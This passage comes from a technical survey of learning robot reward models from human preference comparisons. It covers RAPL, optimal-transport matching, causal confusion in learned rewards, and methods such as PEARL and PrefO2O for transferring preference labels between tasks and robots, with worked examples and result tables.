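| Robot | Shadow Hand | One simulated humanoid with 29 joints |
| Human comparisons | About 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Input per frame | 44 numbers: joints and commands | 539 numbers, including contacts, forces and the movement to copy |
| Longest sample | 8 frames, about 0.33 seconds | 250 frames, 5 seconds |
| Use of the score | Reward during training | Evaluation only |

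HumanScore matched the human preference on 90.8% of test pairs, with a 95% interval from 87.4% to 93.8%. The best conventional measures reached 84%, and joint-angle error reached 80%. The test movements were new, but the robot, the simulator and the four controllers were the same as in training. Each pair had only one label, so the study doesn't show how often two experts would agree.

Two of its findings are relevant to Ding and colleagues' choices for hands. Removing the contact measurements lowered agreement, most clearly for movements on the ground such as kneeling and rolling. Agreement also rose steadily as the model received more of each clip, from one second to five. Sliding and drifting take time to show, so if hands are similar, a reward model limited to a third of a second of joint angles would miss a finger slipping slowly round a bottle cap.

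The controller that succeeded more often sometimes had the lower HumanScore. For movements on the ground, Humanoid-GPT finished 32.9% of attempts and SONIC finished 20.1%, but SONIC had the slightly higher HumanScore, at 26.5 against 24.9.

Such small gaps need care, because the training comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, which can change which controller scores higher. HumanScore converts the reward $r$ for each five-second window to a number between 0 and 1, using $1/(1+e^{-r})$, and then averages. If one controller gets rewards of 0 and 0 on two windows and another gets 3 and −3, both average 0.50. Adding 2 to every reward leaves all the comparisons between windows unchanged, but the averages become 0.88 and 0.63. Subtracting 2 instead makes them 0.12 and 0.37, so the second controller scores higher.

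Liu and colleagues used HumanScore only to evaluate robots. They warn that a policy trained to maximise it could learn to exploit its mistakes, and say that anyone who uses it as a reward should have people judge the results independently.

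## 2023 to 2024: rewards read from the scene, for use on a different robot

A reward model that takes joint angles as input, like Ding and colleagues' model for the Shadow Hand, works only on robots with the same joints. It wouldn't work even on another hand with 24 joints, because the fourth angle might be the bend of the thumb on one hand and the spread of the little finger on the other.

Video avoids this problem if the reward model scores what happens to the objects, such as whether a cup stays upright. But the robot is also visible in the video, so the model may respond to the arm's appearance instead of the cup.

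*XIRL* (2021) learns a reward from videos of differently shaped agents doing the same job. It trains an encoder, a network that turns each video frame into a short list of numbers, so that frames from the same stage of the job get similar numbers. A new agent's reward rises as the numbers for its current frame get closer to the average for the demonstrations' final frames. The reward measures progress towards the goal, but not how the agent got there.

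### Rankings that train the encoder

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, used preferences to train the encoder instead. Their method, representation-aligned preference-based learning or RAPL, starts with a standard image network and retrains only its last layer, which outputs 32 numbers per frame. Someone ranks three videos from best to worst. Training then adjusts the encoder so that the second-best video is closer to the best one than the worst is. If $d$ is the distance between two videos, the encoder gives this ordering the probability

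$$P = \frac{e^{-d(\text{best},\,\text{second})}}{e^{-d(\text{best},\,\text{second})} + e^{-d(\text{best},\,\text{worst})}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with closeness in place of reward.

Suppose the best video shows an arm reaching from the left and lifting a cup by its handle. In the second-best, the arm reaches from the right and also takes the handle. In the worst, it reaches from the left and puts a finger inside the cup. To place the first two videos close together, the encoder has to give less weight to the side the arm reaches from and more to how it grips the cup.

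*SIRL* (2023) asked people directly which trajectories were similar. Using answers from novices, it learned a representation twice as predictive of the true features as its baseline, and the representation worked almost as well for a person whose answers weren't used to train it. Some users found the questions hard because two trajectories could look similar from one viewpoint and different from another.

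### Matching two videos by optimal transport

RAPL still needs a way to measure the distance between videos, which may run at different speeds. It uses optimal transport, the cheapest way to turn one collection of items into another. Each frame of a three-frame video carries a third of the total weight. A transport plan $\mu$ says how much weight moves from each frame of one video to each frame of the other, and moving it costs more if the frames look less alike to the encoder. The best plan is

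$$\mu^* = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_{t}\sum_{t'} c\big(\phi(o_t), \phi(o'_{t'})\big)\,\mu_{t,t'}$$

where $\phi(o_t)$ is the encoder's output for frame $t$ and $c$ is the cost.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the encoder outputs only the distance in centimetres from a block to its goal. In the preferred video the distances are 10, 5 and 0. A robot's attempt has distances of 10, 6 and 1. The pairing with the smallest average difference matches 10 with 10, 6 with 5 and 1 with 0, which gives $(0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67$. Another attempt barely moves the block, with distances of 10, 9 and 8, and its average difference is 4.

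The reward for each frame is minus its share of the cost:

$$r(o_t) = -\sum_{t'} c\big(\phi(o_t), \phi(o'_{t'})\big)\,\mu^*_{t,t'}$$

The first attempt's frames get 0, −0.33 and −0.33. In practice, Tian and colleagues calculated the cost from the angle between the 32-number lists and added a term that makes a good plan faster to compute.

This calculation doesn't depend on the order of the frames. A video that begins with the block in the goal and pushes it out, with distances of 0, 5 and 10, would match the preferred video exactly. A robot that starts with the block outside the goal can't reverse the whole video, but it could do the steps of a longer job in the wrong order. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) gives an example in which a robot completes the subgoals in reverse order and gets the same reward as one that completes them in the right order. In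 *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added information about order to the calculation and found that this helped on Meta-world tasks.

### From one simulated robot to another

Tian and colleagues first tested RAPL on a single robot at a time. In a simulated tabletop task, a Franka arm had to push two objects to a goal, and the preference was for pushing them together. A script ranked the videos with the reward

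$$r^* = -\max(d_1, d_2) - \lVert p_1 - p_2 \rVert$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the objects' distances from the goal and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their positions. With 150 rankings, RAPL led to a success rate of about 70%, close to training on the true reward. An ordinary reward model trained on the same rankings reached about 10% at most. So did optimal transport with five other kinds of encoder, including *XIRL*'s, which suggests that the improvement came from the encoder and not just from matching videos. RAPL reached about 45% with only 25 rankings.

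This comparison understates the human effort behind RAPL, because its reward also needs preferred videos to match against. Tian and colleagues supplied ten expert demonstrations for this purpose. The ordinary reward model scored images without any demonstrations.

They then trained the encoder on videos of the Franka arm and used the reward to train a policy for a Kuka arm. That policy again did about as well as one trained on the true reward, while the other methods hardly succeeded. The learned reward was somewhat less accurate on the Kuka, where its rank correlation with the true reward was 0.47, compared with 0.59 on the Franka. The ordinary reward model's correlations were 0.31 on the Kuka and 0.38 on the Franka.

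Heat maps of the images gave a likely reason. RAPL's encoder responded mainly to the objects, the point of contact and the goal. The ordinary model's encoder responded to the arm and the background, and it still gave the arm a lot of weight after training on 300 rankings.

A simpler test used X-MAGICAL, the two-dimensional world from *XIRL*, where agents of different shapes push objects into a zone. An encoder trained on a short stick also guided a medium stick, and success at pushing two objects together rose from about 60% to 80%. A reward based on the objects should produce this improvement, because the longer stick is physically better at keeping them together. In another test, an encoder trained on the short stick was used to train a gripper to keep objects out of a forbidden area.

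All of these transfers were in simulation, used scripted rankings, and kept the same task. The results support moving a reward between robots that do the same job, but don't show that RAPL would help a robot with an unseen task.

### Twenty human rankings for a real arm

In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested RAPL with a person's rankings on a real Franka arm. The three tasks were to lift a cup by its handle without touching the inside, pick up a bag of crisps by its edges, and take a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl. For each task, they trained a policy on 100 demonstrations that included both good and bad ways of doing it.

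A user then ranked videos 20 times per task. RAPL used these to learn a reward, and the reward produced 200 synthetic rankings, which the researchers used to fine-tune the policy by direct preference optimization. Collecting 200 rankings from a person would have taken about a day per task. The user judged the arm's behaviour in 15 arrangements of each scene. The table gives the share the user considered good:

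| Task | Before tuning | RAPL, 20 rankings | Ordinary reward model, 20 | Ordinary reward model, 60 | 100 human rankings used directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 20% | 80% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Fork | 20% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Crisps | 40% | 70% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

RAPL averaged 67%, the same as direct training on five times as many human rankings. With 15 trials per figure, differences of 10 points could easily be chance, but the improvement over the original policy is much larger. The rankings expressed real human preferences about how to do a task, which a success label would not capture. However, each task had its own rankings, and the arm never changed, so the hardware tests provide no evidence of transfer to another robot.

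*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* also uses optimal transport to infer labels for unlabelled video pairs from a few labelled ones. It compares the videos using a general video model's internal representation.

The difference in bodies is greatest when a reward learned from people is used on a robot. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) learns a reward from videos of people, treating the movement at each step of a demonstration as what the person preferred at that moment. Using this reward raised a real robot's success rate by over 30% with an hour of practice. Because no one compared attempts, the reward reflects what people did rather than which of two robot behaviours they would choose.

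### Learning from good and bad attempts

*XIRL* assumes that every demonstration succeeds. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) dropped that assumption in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*. They used four bodies in X-MAGICAL (a short, a medium and a long stick, and a gripper with pincers) and a task of pushing three blocks into a zone. They trained each reward on 200 attempts by each of three of these bodies and tested it on the medium stick. Equal numbers of the training attempts got zero, one, two and three blocks into the zone.

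*XIRL* failed on this data, and the medium stick couldn't get even one block close to the zone. The method lines up the stages of different videos, but a failed attempt has no stage that corresponds to pushing in the third block. Lining up the endings makes a failed attempt look like a successful one, and the learned reward did rise at the end of a failed attempt. Mattson and colleagues had given *XIRL* correct images of the goal, so an unreliable goal can't explain the failure.

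They tried three kinds of feedback, all from a script:

- **Comparisons.** An ordinary reward model learned from 5,000 comparisons, some of them between different bodies.
- **Rankings of three.** An encoder learned from ranked triplets, as in RAPL, but the reward was the distance to a goal image instead of optimal transport.
- **Ratings.** The script sorted about 600 attempts into 18 groups by quality, and *XIRL* lined up videos only within each group.

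| Reward for the medium stick | Correct on held-out pairs | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| *XIRL*, successful attempts only | 84% | Pushed in all three blocks quickly |
| *XIRL*, mixed attempts | 75% | Couldn't get one block close |
| Comparisons | 85% | Much better, but often settled for the blocks it could get in one push |
| Rankings of three | 67% | Poor |
| Ratings | 71% | Slightly worse than with comparisons |

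The ratings needed about an eighth as many labels as the comparisons for a similar result, but neither fully made up for bad demonstrations. The policy trained with comparisons got little further reward after two blocks, so training did little to make it go back for the third.

The poor result for rankings of three seems to contradict RAPL, especially since training used about 128,000 triplets. Mattson and colleagues suggest that the mixed data or the simpler distance may be responsible, but they didn't test optimal transport. The good result for comparisons is easier to reconcile with RAPL, because Tian and colleagues gave their ordinary reward model at most 300 rankings, and it was improving slightly as they added more.

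The table also shows that accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to how well the policy performed. *XIRL* trained on mixed data predicted more pairs correctly than the ratings method did, but its policy was useless.

### High accuracy and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues had already studied this problem in detail in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They trained reward models on 52,326 scripted comparisons for each of three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a point, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

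| Task | Correct on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In each case, the bad policy had a higher learned reward than the good one (45.0 compared with 3.4 for reaching), so the learning algorithm had worked as intended.

In nearly all the training videos for feeding, the spoon approached the mouth from in front of the face. The reward model learned to give higher scores to smaller signed distances from the mouth, where positions behind the mouth count as negative. Suppose the score is minus that distance in centimetres. A spoon 20 cm in front scores −20 and a spoon at the mouth correctly scores higher, at 0, but a spoon 20 cm behind the mouth scores +20. Held-out comparisons can't reveal this mistake if they also show only spoons in front. A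 policy that maximises the score will move the spoon behind the person's head.

This is causal confusion, in which the reward model relies on something that accompanies good behaviour in the training data but doesn't make it good. In the reaching task, better attempts had slightly faster joints, so the policy folded the arm and spun it. Removing joint angles and speeds from the model's input greatly improved reaching, but removing irrelevant inputs didn't help feeding, where the misleading input was the distance to the mouth. Joint angles were irrelevant to these tasks, but they may be what matters when judging whether fingers are human-like, and the misleading feature there could be something else.

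Camera images contain many more incidental details, such as the lighting or the colour of the table. They can also leave out information that the preferences depend on. In another feeding test, the arm succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's input included all of that information, but 4% of the time when it left out information about the food. Without it, the arm brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The same could happen if the camera's view of the spoon were blocked.

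More comparisons and larger networks didn't reliably help. With noisy labels, one model got 99.5% of its validation pairs right but led to worse behaviour than a model that got 98.5% right. When Tien and colleagues penalised policies for moving away from the training data, the results got worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well. In a preliminary test, they collected fresh comparisons from the latest policy over 50 rounds, but the problem remained.

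On a simulated running robot, however, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the larger datasets gave a reward that roughly agreed with the true one. For scratching, adding an input that reported whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion drastically improved performance. The preference was much easier to learn when the model didn't have to infer what counts as a scratch from positions and forces.

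### Asking for reasons

One response is to choose comparisons that separate the real cause of a preference from a coincidence. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds with deliberate coincidences. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. The agent usually stops at the goal in the recordings, so a reward model may learn to reward still water. Their method picks the attempt whose rank would give the model the most information, then inserts it into a complete ranking of the attempts so far. On a version with lava, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7, but the statistical evidence across the six tasks was modest, with five runs each. The method also can't help if every available recording contains the same coincidence.

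A person can supply the missing information by saying why one attempt was better. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asks users which features mattered. If someone prefers one mushroom to another for its spiciness and colour, the method creates new training examples by swapping the other features between the two mushrooms and keeping the label. The method requires a list of features for users to choose from.

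Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, accept reasons in ordinary language. A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. An encoder turns the trajectory into a vector $\phi(\tau)$, and the reward is $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$. The method, ReCouPLe, splits the trajectory's vector into a part along the reason and a remainder:

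$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

Each part contributes a share of the reward. One loss trains the reason's share to predict the choice. In the stricter version of ReCouPLe, another loss penalises the squared difference between the two trajectories' remaining shares.

Suppose a user prefers that the robot pick up a large box, and in every comparison the large box is red and the small one blue. The part of the reward that comes from the user's reason is 2 for the large box and 1 for the small one. The remainder, which has come to depend on colour, is 3 for red and 0 for blue. The large red box therefore scores 5 and the small blue box 1, but if the colours are swapped, the small red box scores 4 and the large blue box 2. The penalty on the original pair is $(3 - 0)^2 = 9$, so training shrinks the colour difference.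 Once that difference reaches zero, the large box scores one point more than the small one, whichever of them is red.

The formula alone doesn't stop the encoder from storing colour along the reason's direction. It probably helped that the larger cube was red in some training tasks and blue in others, with "the cube is larger" as the reason in all of them. An ordinary reward model trained on the same mixture of tasks did worse, so variety alone wasn't enough. The table gives accuracy after Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours:

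| Simulated test | Ordinary model, one task | Ordinary model, several tasks | Stricter ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up larger cube, object positions as input, two tasks | 54% | 60% | 82% |
| Same task from images, two tasks | 17% | 17% | 71% |
| Same task from images, four tasks | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push an object, background colour swapped | 23% | 37% | 71% |

The 17% accuracy is far below chance because the model made confident predictions based on colour. A looser version of ReCouPLe, which requires only that the reason explain more of the difference than the remainder does, reached 79% in the last test. Users may not need to explain every choice, since accuracy in the first test was still 78% with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons.

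The improvement on an unseen task was smaller. Hwang and colleagues trained on pushing an object, pushing it past a wall, and picking and placing it past a wall. They then tested on picking and placing without a wall, without collecting new comparisons. Accuracy was 66% with the stricter version and 55% with the ordinary model, where guessing would give 50%. Policies trained on the ReCouPLe reward also did better than those trained on the ordinary model's reward. This matters because accuracy had been misleading in Tien and colleagues' tests.

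All of these experiments were simulated, and a script with access to the true reward wrote the reasons. A person might give a vague reason, or mention only one of several things that influenced the choice.

People who can't explain the reason for a preference may still be able to demonstrate it by changing the scene. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the robot had to learn a preference about being near a laptop that always stood in the same place beside a cup. Corrections to the arm's path couldn't distinguish the laptop from its location, and every model associated the preference with the area near both objects. When the training data included moving the laptop away, a model built around relations between objects learned that the preference was tied to the laptop. The earlier method from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, in which a person teaches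 the missing feature, still couldn't learn this because its input contained too little information about the scene.

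## 2023 to 2026: reusing old comparisons on a new task or robot

Hejna and Sadigh's pre-trained reward model reduced the number of comparisons a new task needed, but the task still needed some. Liu, Du and colleagues tried to avoid new comparisons altogether by inferring the new task's labels from those of an old task. They described the method in *Zero-shot Preference Learning for Offline RL via Optimal Transport* (2023) and published it in 2024 as *PEARL*.

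Suppose people have compared a robot's attempts at opening a drawer, and the robot also has many unlabelled attempts at closing a window. If we knew which window attempt corresponded to which drawer attempt, we could copy the preference labels from the drawer attempts to the window attempts. PEARL looks for this correspondence without any preference labels for the window attempts.

### Matching two tasks by distance

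RAPL used optimal transport to compare the frames of one video with the frames of another. That works poorly between tasks, because a good attempt at a drawer task may look nothing like a good attempt at a window task. PEARL measures distances only between attempts at the same task, then looks for a way to match attempts across tasks that preserves those distances. Two attempts that are far apart in one task should match two that are far apart in the other.

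Let $d_{ii'}$ be the distance between trajectories $i$ and $i'$ in the source task, which has labels, and let $d'_{jj'}$ be the distance between trajectories $j$ and $j'$ in the target task, which has none. The transport plan $T$ says how much of each source trajectory's weight goes to each target trajectory. The best plan minimises

$$\sum_{i,i'}\sum_{j,j'} \left| d_{ii'} - d'_{jj'} \right|^2 T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}$$

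and must use up exactly the weight of every trajectory. The minimum is the square of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the two sets. A plan costs more if it pairs two similar source trajectories with two very different target trajectories, or the reverse. The term that solvers usually add for speed also spreads the weight more evenly, so a trajectory can have several partial partners.

### A perfect match can be backwards

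Suppose each task has only two trajectories, one good and one bad, and they are 5 units apart in both tasks. Matching good with good and bad with bad gives zero error, but so does matching good with bad, because the only distance being compared is 5 in both tasks. The error therefore can't be used to tell the correct match from the one that reverses the label.

A third, middling trajectory can settle it if its distances to the other two are unequal:

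| Source pair | Distance | Distance between partners, correct match | Distance between partners, swapped match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Good and middling | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bad and middling | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The correct match still has a cost of 0. The swapped match has two errors of 2 units, and each trajectory has a weight of 1/3, so the cost is $2 \times (2^2 + 2^2)/9 = 1.78$. The factor of 2 appears because the sum counts each pair in both orders.

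This only works if the middling attempt has a similar position relative to the good and bad attempts in both tasks. In the source task, it resembles the good attempt. If it resembled the bad attempt in the target task, the swapped match would have a cost of 0 and the correct match a cost of 1.78. More trajectories make the match more definite, but they don't guarantee that it matches good behaviour in one task to good behaviour in the other.

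This problem had already appeared in work on imitation. In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker from a single recording of a running "cheetah", a robot with a different shape. The walker's reward increased as the distances among its states and actions became more like the cheetah's. Depending on the random seed, the walker learned to move either forwards or backwards.

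The theory in the same paper predicts this. If the two tasks differ only by a change that preserves distances, such as a reflection, the behaviour the method recovers may differ from the best one by such a change. Fickinger and colleagues found the right behaviour by running several random seeds, but someone still has to know that forwards is the right direction.

### Carrying the labels across

Once PEARL has a match, it works out each new label as a weighted vote. Let $y_{ii'}$ be 1 if source trajectory $i$ beat $i'$, 0 if it lost and 0.5 for a tie. The label for target trajectories $j$ and $j'$ is then

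$$\hat y_{jj'} = \frac{\sum_{i,i'} T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}\,y_{ii'}}{\sum_{i,i'} T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}}$$

Suppose the source task has trajectories A and B, and A was preferred. Target trajectory X gets 90% of its weight from A and 10% from B, and Y has the reverse. Pairing X with A and Y with B contributes $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ to the label in favour of X. The cases where X and Y are matched to the same source trajectory have a total weight of 0.18 and count as ties, so they contribute half of that, 0.09. The label is therefore 0.90 in favour of X. If the match were less distinct, with shares of 60% and 40%, the label would be only 0.60.

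Some of these labels will be wrong, so PEARL's reward model treats each reward as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a spread, instead of a single number. This could reduce the influence of wrong labels. Suppose the model already correctly favours X by 3 points. A wrong label pushes the scores with a strength of 0.95, about 20 times the 0.05 from a correct label. If the difference has a standard deviation of 3 and training averages over that spread, the pushes become about 0.80 and 0.20, so the wrong label has only four times the influence of the correct one.

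The harm from label errors depends on the data. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, randomly flipped a fifth of the human labels in several simulated datasets. With the Preference Transformer as the reward model, the average return fell from 74 to 50 on one dataset of a hopping robot but stayed at 109 on one dataset of a walking robot.

However, those errors were scattered, while a backwards match reverses every label at once. The wrong labels are then consistent with one another, so a reward model can't detect the error from conflicts between them.

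### What PEARL showed

Liu and colleagues tested PEARL on arm tasks from Meta-World and Robomimic, another collection of manipulation tasks. They report that the labels transferred accurately between tasks and that the policies worked well. PEARL also did much better than earlier methods when comparisons were scarce.

A script, rather than people, produced the labels. Each source task supplied only four labelled trajectories, a mix of random attempts and expert ones (or the best available). These are easy to tell apart, as they were in SkiP's kitchen. Expert attempts may also resemble one another more than random ones do, which would make the two groups easier to identify during matching. The results suggest that labels for basic competence can transfer between related simulated tasks, but they don't show that a person's preferences about how a robot moves would also transfer.

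PEARL also assumes that both tasks describe the robot with the same list of states and actions, so it isn't suited to a robot with a different body. The matching itself doesn't need this assumption, and Fickinger and colleagues used it to transfer a swing-up motion from a pendulum described by 3 numbers to a pole on a cart described by 5.

### Human labels for a hopper, used on a walker

If somebody already knows how two robots' bodies correspond, nobody has to search for a match. Rajaram and colleagues used 500 human comparisons of a simulated one-legged hopper to train a two-legged walker. They copied the hopper's thigh, lower leg and foot readings to both of the walker's legs, which expanded the state from 11 numbers to 17 and the commands from 3 to 6.

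They split the comparisons into preferred and rejected segments and train an encoder to place the two sets far apart, instead of using the Bradley-Terry formula for their reward model. The reward is the similarity between the robot's recent movement and a summary of the whole preferred set.

Over eight seeds, the walker trained on the hopper's comparisons did only a few points worse than one trained on the walker's own comparisons. Human judgements about one body therefore transferred to a different one, although only in simulation. The transfer worked even though the map between the two bodies was physically unrealistic. It had both of the walker's legs moving in the same way at the same time, which a competent walker doesn't do.

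This preference was easy to transfer, however, because people had judged the hopper on speed and stability, which are just as useful to a walker. The map also depended on the two robots having nearly the same leg. Writing a map from a five-fingered hand to a two-jaw gripper would be much harder.

### PrefO2O: matching the comparisons themselves

In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to learn the correspondence between robots. They argue that distances between raw states and actions depend too much on the task and the robot. Their method instead matches tasks in a learned space and transfers a pre-trained reward model along with the labels.

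During training on the source tasks, each task has its own small input network, called an adapter, which converts its states and actions to a common size. Shared layers then turn each segment into a short list of numbers, $z$. For a comparison between segments A and B, a variational autoencoder compresses the difference $\Delta z = z_A - z_B$ to a point in the "preference space".

Training also penalises any task whose points differ in average or spread from those of the other tasks, and requires the points to predict which segment people chose. The source tasks all share one reward model, which is trained on the same comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

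On the new task, the robot trains with PEBBLE's algorithm, starting from the pre-trained reward model and shared layers. The autoencoder stays frozen. The method pairs new trajectories as they arrive, places each pair in the preference space, and matches these pairs to the old comparisons using Gromov-Wasserstein distance. Each new pair takes the label with the most weight among the old comparisons matched to it.

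Each label has a confidence weight:

$$w = p_{\max} \times \exp\left(-\frac{D}{\bar D}\right)$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the winning label's share of the vote, $D$ is the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the new pair, and $\bar D$ is its average error on the old pairs. If A gets 70% of the vote and the error is average, the weight is $0.7 \times 0.37 = 0.26$. If the error is twice the average, as it might be for unfamiliar behaviour, the weight falls to 0.09. Early in training, most pairs resemble the old comparisons, and less familiar pairs are added gradually.

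The reversal problem could return here. Swapping A and B in every pair changes the sign of every difference but leaves the distances between differences the same. If the batch contains pairs in both orders and the autoencoder treats opposites symmetrically, distances alone can't separate "A is better" from "B is better". The labels in the tests were accurate enough to be useful, so something probably broke the symmetry, perhaps the autoencoder itself.

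### Results with the same robot

The source labels came from people. Graduate students and staff who had some experience with robot arms gave 100 comparisons per source task, and nobody labelled the new task. Wang and colleagues used Meta-World, Robosuite (another set of simulated arm tasks) and a simulated walker:

| New task | Sources with the same robot | Sources with a different robot |
|---|---|---|
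| Any of five Meta-World tasks, such as opening a door | Three of the other four | Stack and Pick-Place from Robosuite |
| Robosuite Stack | Pick-Place and Lift | Three Meta-World tasks |
| Robosuite Pick-Place | Stack and Lift | Three Meta-World tasks |
| Walker Walk | Walker Stand and Walker Run | Not tested |

PrefO2O did better than three other methods. The first was PEARL, adapted to learn while the robot practised. The second was Hejna and Sadigh's method, which also got 100 human comparisons on the new task. It did poorly, but it had only a few hundred source comparisons, far fewer than in the original experiment. The third was RL-VLM-F, in which GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, labels images of the robot's attempts.

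PrefO2O also matched or beat two reference methods that had access to the true reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that it did better because its reward model was already trained. That could explain its advantage over PEBBLE with scripted labels, which had to learn a reward from scratch, but not its advantage over soft actor-critic, which trained directly on the true reward. The learned reward may have been easier to train on than the true one.

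When Wang and colleagues tested the method with parts removed, removing the learned space hurt performance most consistently. Without the pre-trained reward model, the robot learned more slowly at first but caught up later on several tasks. Using a single source task sometimes worked nearly as well as using several, depending on which one they chose.

Most of what transferred seems to have been a preference for making progress on the task. In the learned space, the direction from "worse" to "better" was most closely related to how much nearer the gripper got to the object, less to how straight the path was, and least to how smooth the motion was. Wang and colleagues also checked the inferred labels against a script that had access to the true reward. The result is good evidence that human comparisons can teach a new task, but weaker evidence that they can teach a style.

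### Results with a different robot

Every transfer method did worse when the source comparisons came from a different robot. PrefO2O lost between 5 and 15 percentage points, and the accuracy of PEARL's labels collapsed. To run PEARL in this setting, Wang and colleagues padded the shorter lists of states and actions with zeros. The match was probably poor because the raw distances measured different things on the two robots. The padding is a less likely cause, since added zeros don't change the ordinary distance between two attempts by the same robot.

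RL-VLM-F's accuracy also collapsed, which is strange. GPT-4o labels the new robot's attempts from images and uses no source comparisons, so changing the source robot shouldn't affect its accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute its errors to judging by appearance, but that problem would affect both settings equally. Until someone explains this drop, the size of PrefO2O's advantage across robots is doubtful.

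If a new robot's states and actions don't have the same dimensions as those in any source task, PrefO2O's adapter starts with random weights. The method has to use this untrained adapter to place trajectories in the preference space, then train the adapter on the resulting labels. This may account for some of the loss.

The experiments also transferred preferences only between fairly similar robots, from one arm with a gripper to another. None transferred them from an arm to a five-fingered hand.

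Wang and colleagues did use a real robot, a seven-joint Kinova Jaco2 arm with a two-finger gripper. They trained policies in simulation and ran each one ten times:

| Task on the real arm | PrefO2O | PEARL |
|---|---|---|
| Stack one cube on another | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pick up an object and put it in a container | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The combined difference, 13 successes compared with 3, is too large to attribute to chance. A policy trained on transferred labels can therefore work on real hardware, though the labels had already been transferred in simulation.

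### Recognising a style instead of matching it

A different approach is to train a network to recognise preferences, then use it to label the new task's recordings. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* with a vision-language-action model, a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Their labels name styles, such as "grasp low" or "grasp high", without ranking them, and the user asks for the one they want.

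The model trains on labelled source tasks to act in the requested style. It also learns to answer questions about recordings, such as whether the robot grasped the object low or high. A frozen copy then labels the new task's demonstrations, and the policy trains on the labelled demonstrations. The question means the same thing in every task, so the labels low and high can't get swapped, as they could when matching by distances alone.

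In simulation, each of five styles had eight source tasks and one new task with a different combination of objects. The inferred labels were 96.4% correct on average. Robots trained with them followed the requested style in 83.8% of attempts, compared with 59.4% for ordinary training without labels on the new task. The following table gives results for two styles, as the percentage of attempts that completed the task and the percentage that followed the request:

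| Training on the new task | Where to place the object: completed / followed | Where to grasp it: completed / followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 / 80 | 85 / 88 |
| Demonstrations without labels | 69 / 52 | 95 / 50 |
| Demonstrations with shuffled labels | 66 / 50 | 92 / 55 |
| Demonstrations with inferred labels | 86 / 83 | 95 / 90 |
| Demonstrations with true labels | 84 / 98 | 98 / 96 |

The policy followed most requests before any training on the new task. Training on unlabelled demonstrations reduced its rate of following requests to chance, but using the inferred labels prevented this drop. A preference prior can therefore transfer to a new task and then be lost when the robot trains on that task.

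Hong and colleagues also tested the method on a real UR5e arm. The arm learned to pass near an obstacle or far from it while picking and placing objects, then had to do the same while pushing a bowl. In another test, it learned direct and bank shots in air hockey, then had to make them in billiards. It used the requested style in 37 of 40 trials with inferred labels, compared with 21 of 40 without them. All the trials used the same arm. The new demonstrations had to include both styles, so the method saves the work of labelling them but not of recording them.

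### When old comparisons should carry over

Matching uses the pattern of the robot's behaviour, and labels add people's opinion of it. Labels from one task apply to another only if the same kind of behaviour is better in both. This was true in PrefO2O's arm tasks, where going straight to the object generally helps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks whose preferences depend on entirely new aspects of behaviour remain an open problem.

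Transferring labels is harder when a robot's attempts at two tasks vary in the same way but people prefer different behaviour in each. Suppose the attempts at each task vary mainly in speed. People may want the robot to close a window briskly but carry a bowl of soup slowly. The distances between attempts could follow exactly the same pattern in both tasks, and matching fast attempts with fast ones would give the soup task the wrong labels. More unlabelled attempts wouldn't reveal the mistake.

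A few new comparisons could show whether labels transferred from an old task are reversed on the new one. If the transferred labels are either 85% right or completely reversed, which makes them 15% right, checking them against five reliable answers and going with the majority would identify the correct case 97% of the time. Detecting a task where people's reasons are different would take more answers, because the transferred labels might then be right about half the time, which is harder to distinguish from 85% than a full reversal is.

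## 2024 to 2026: preferences used to fine-tune general robot policies

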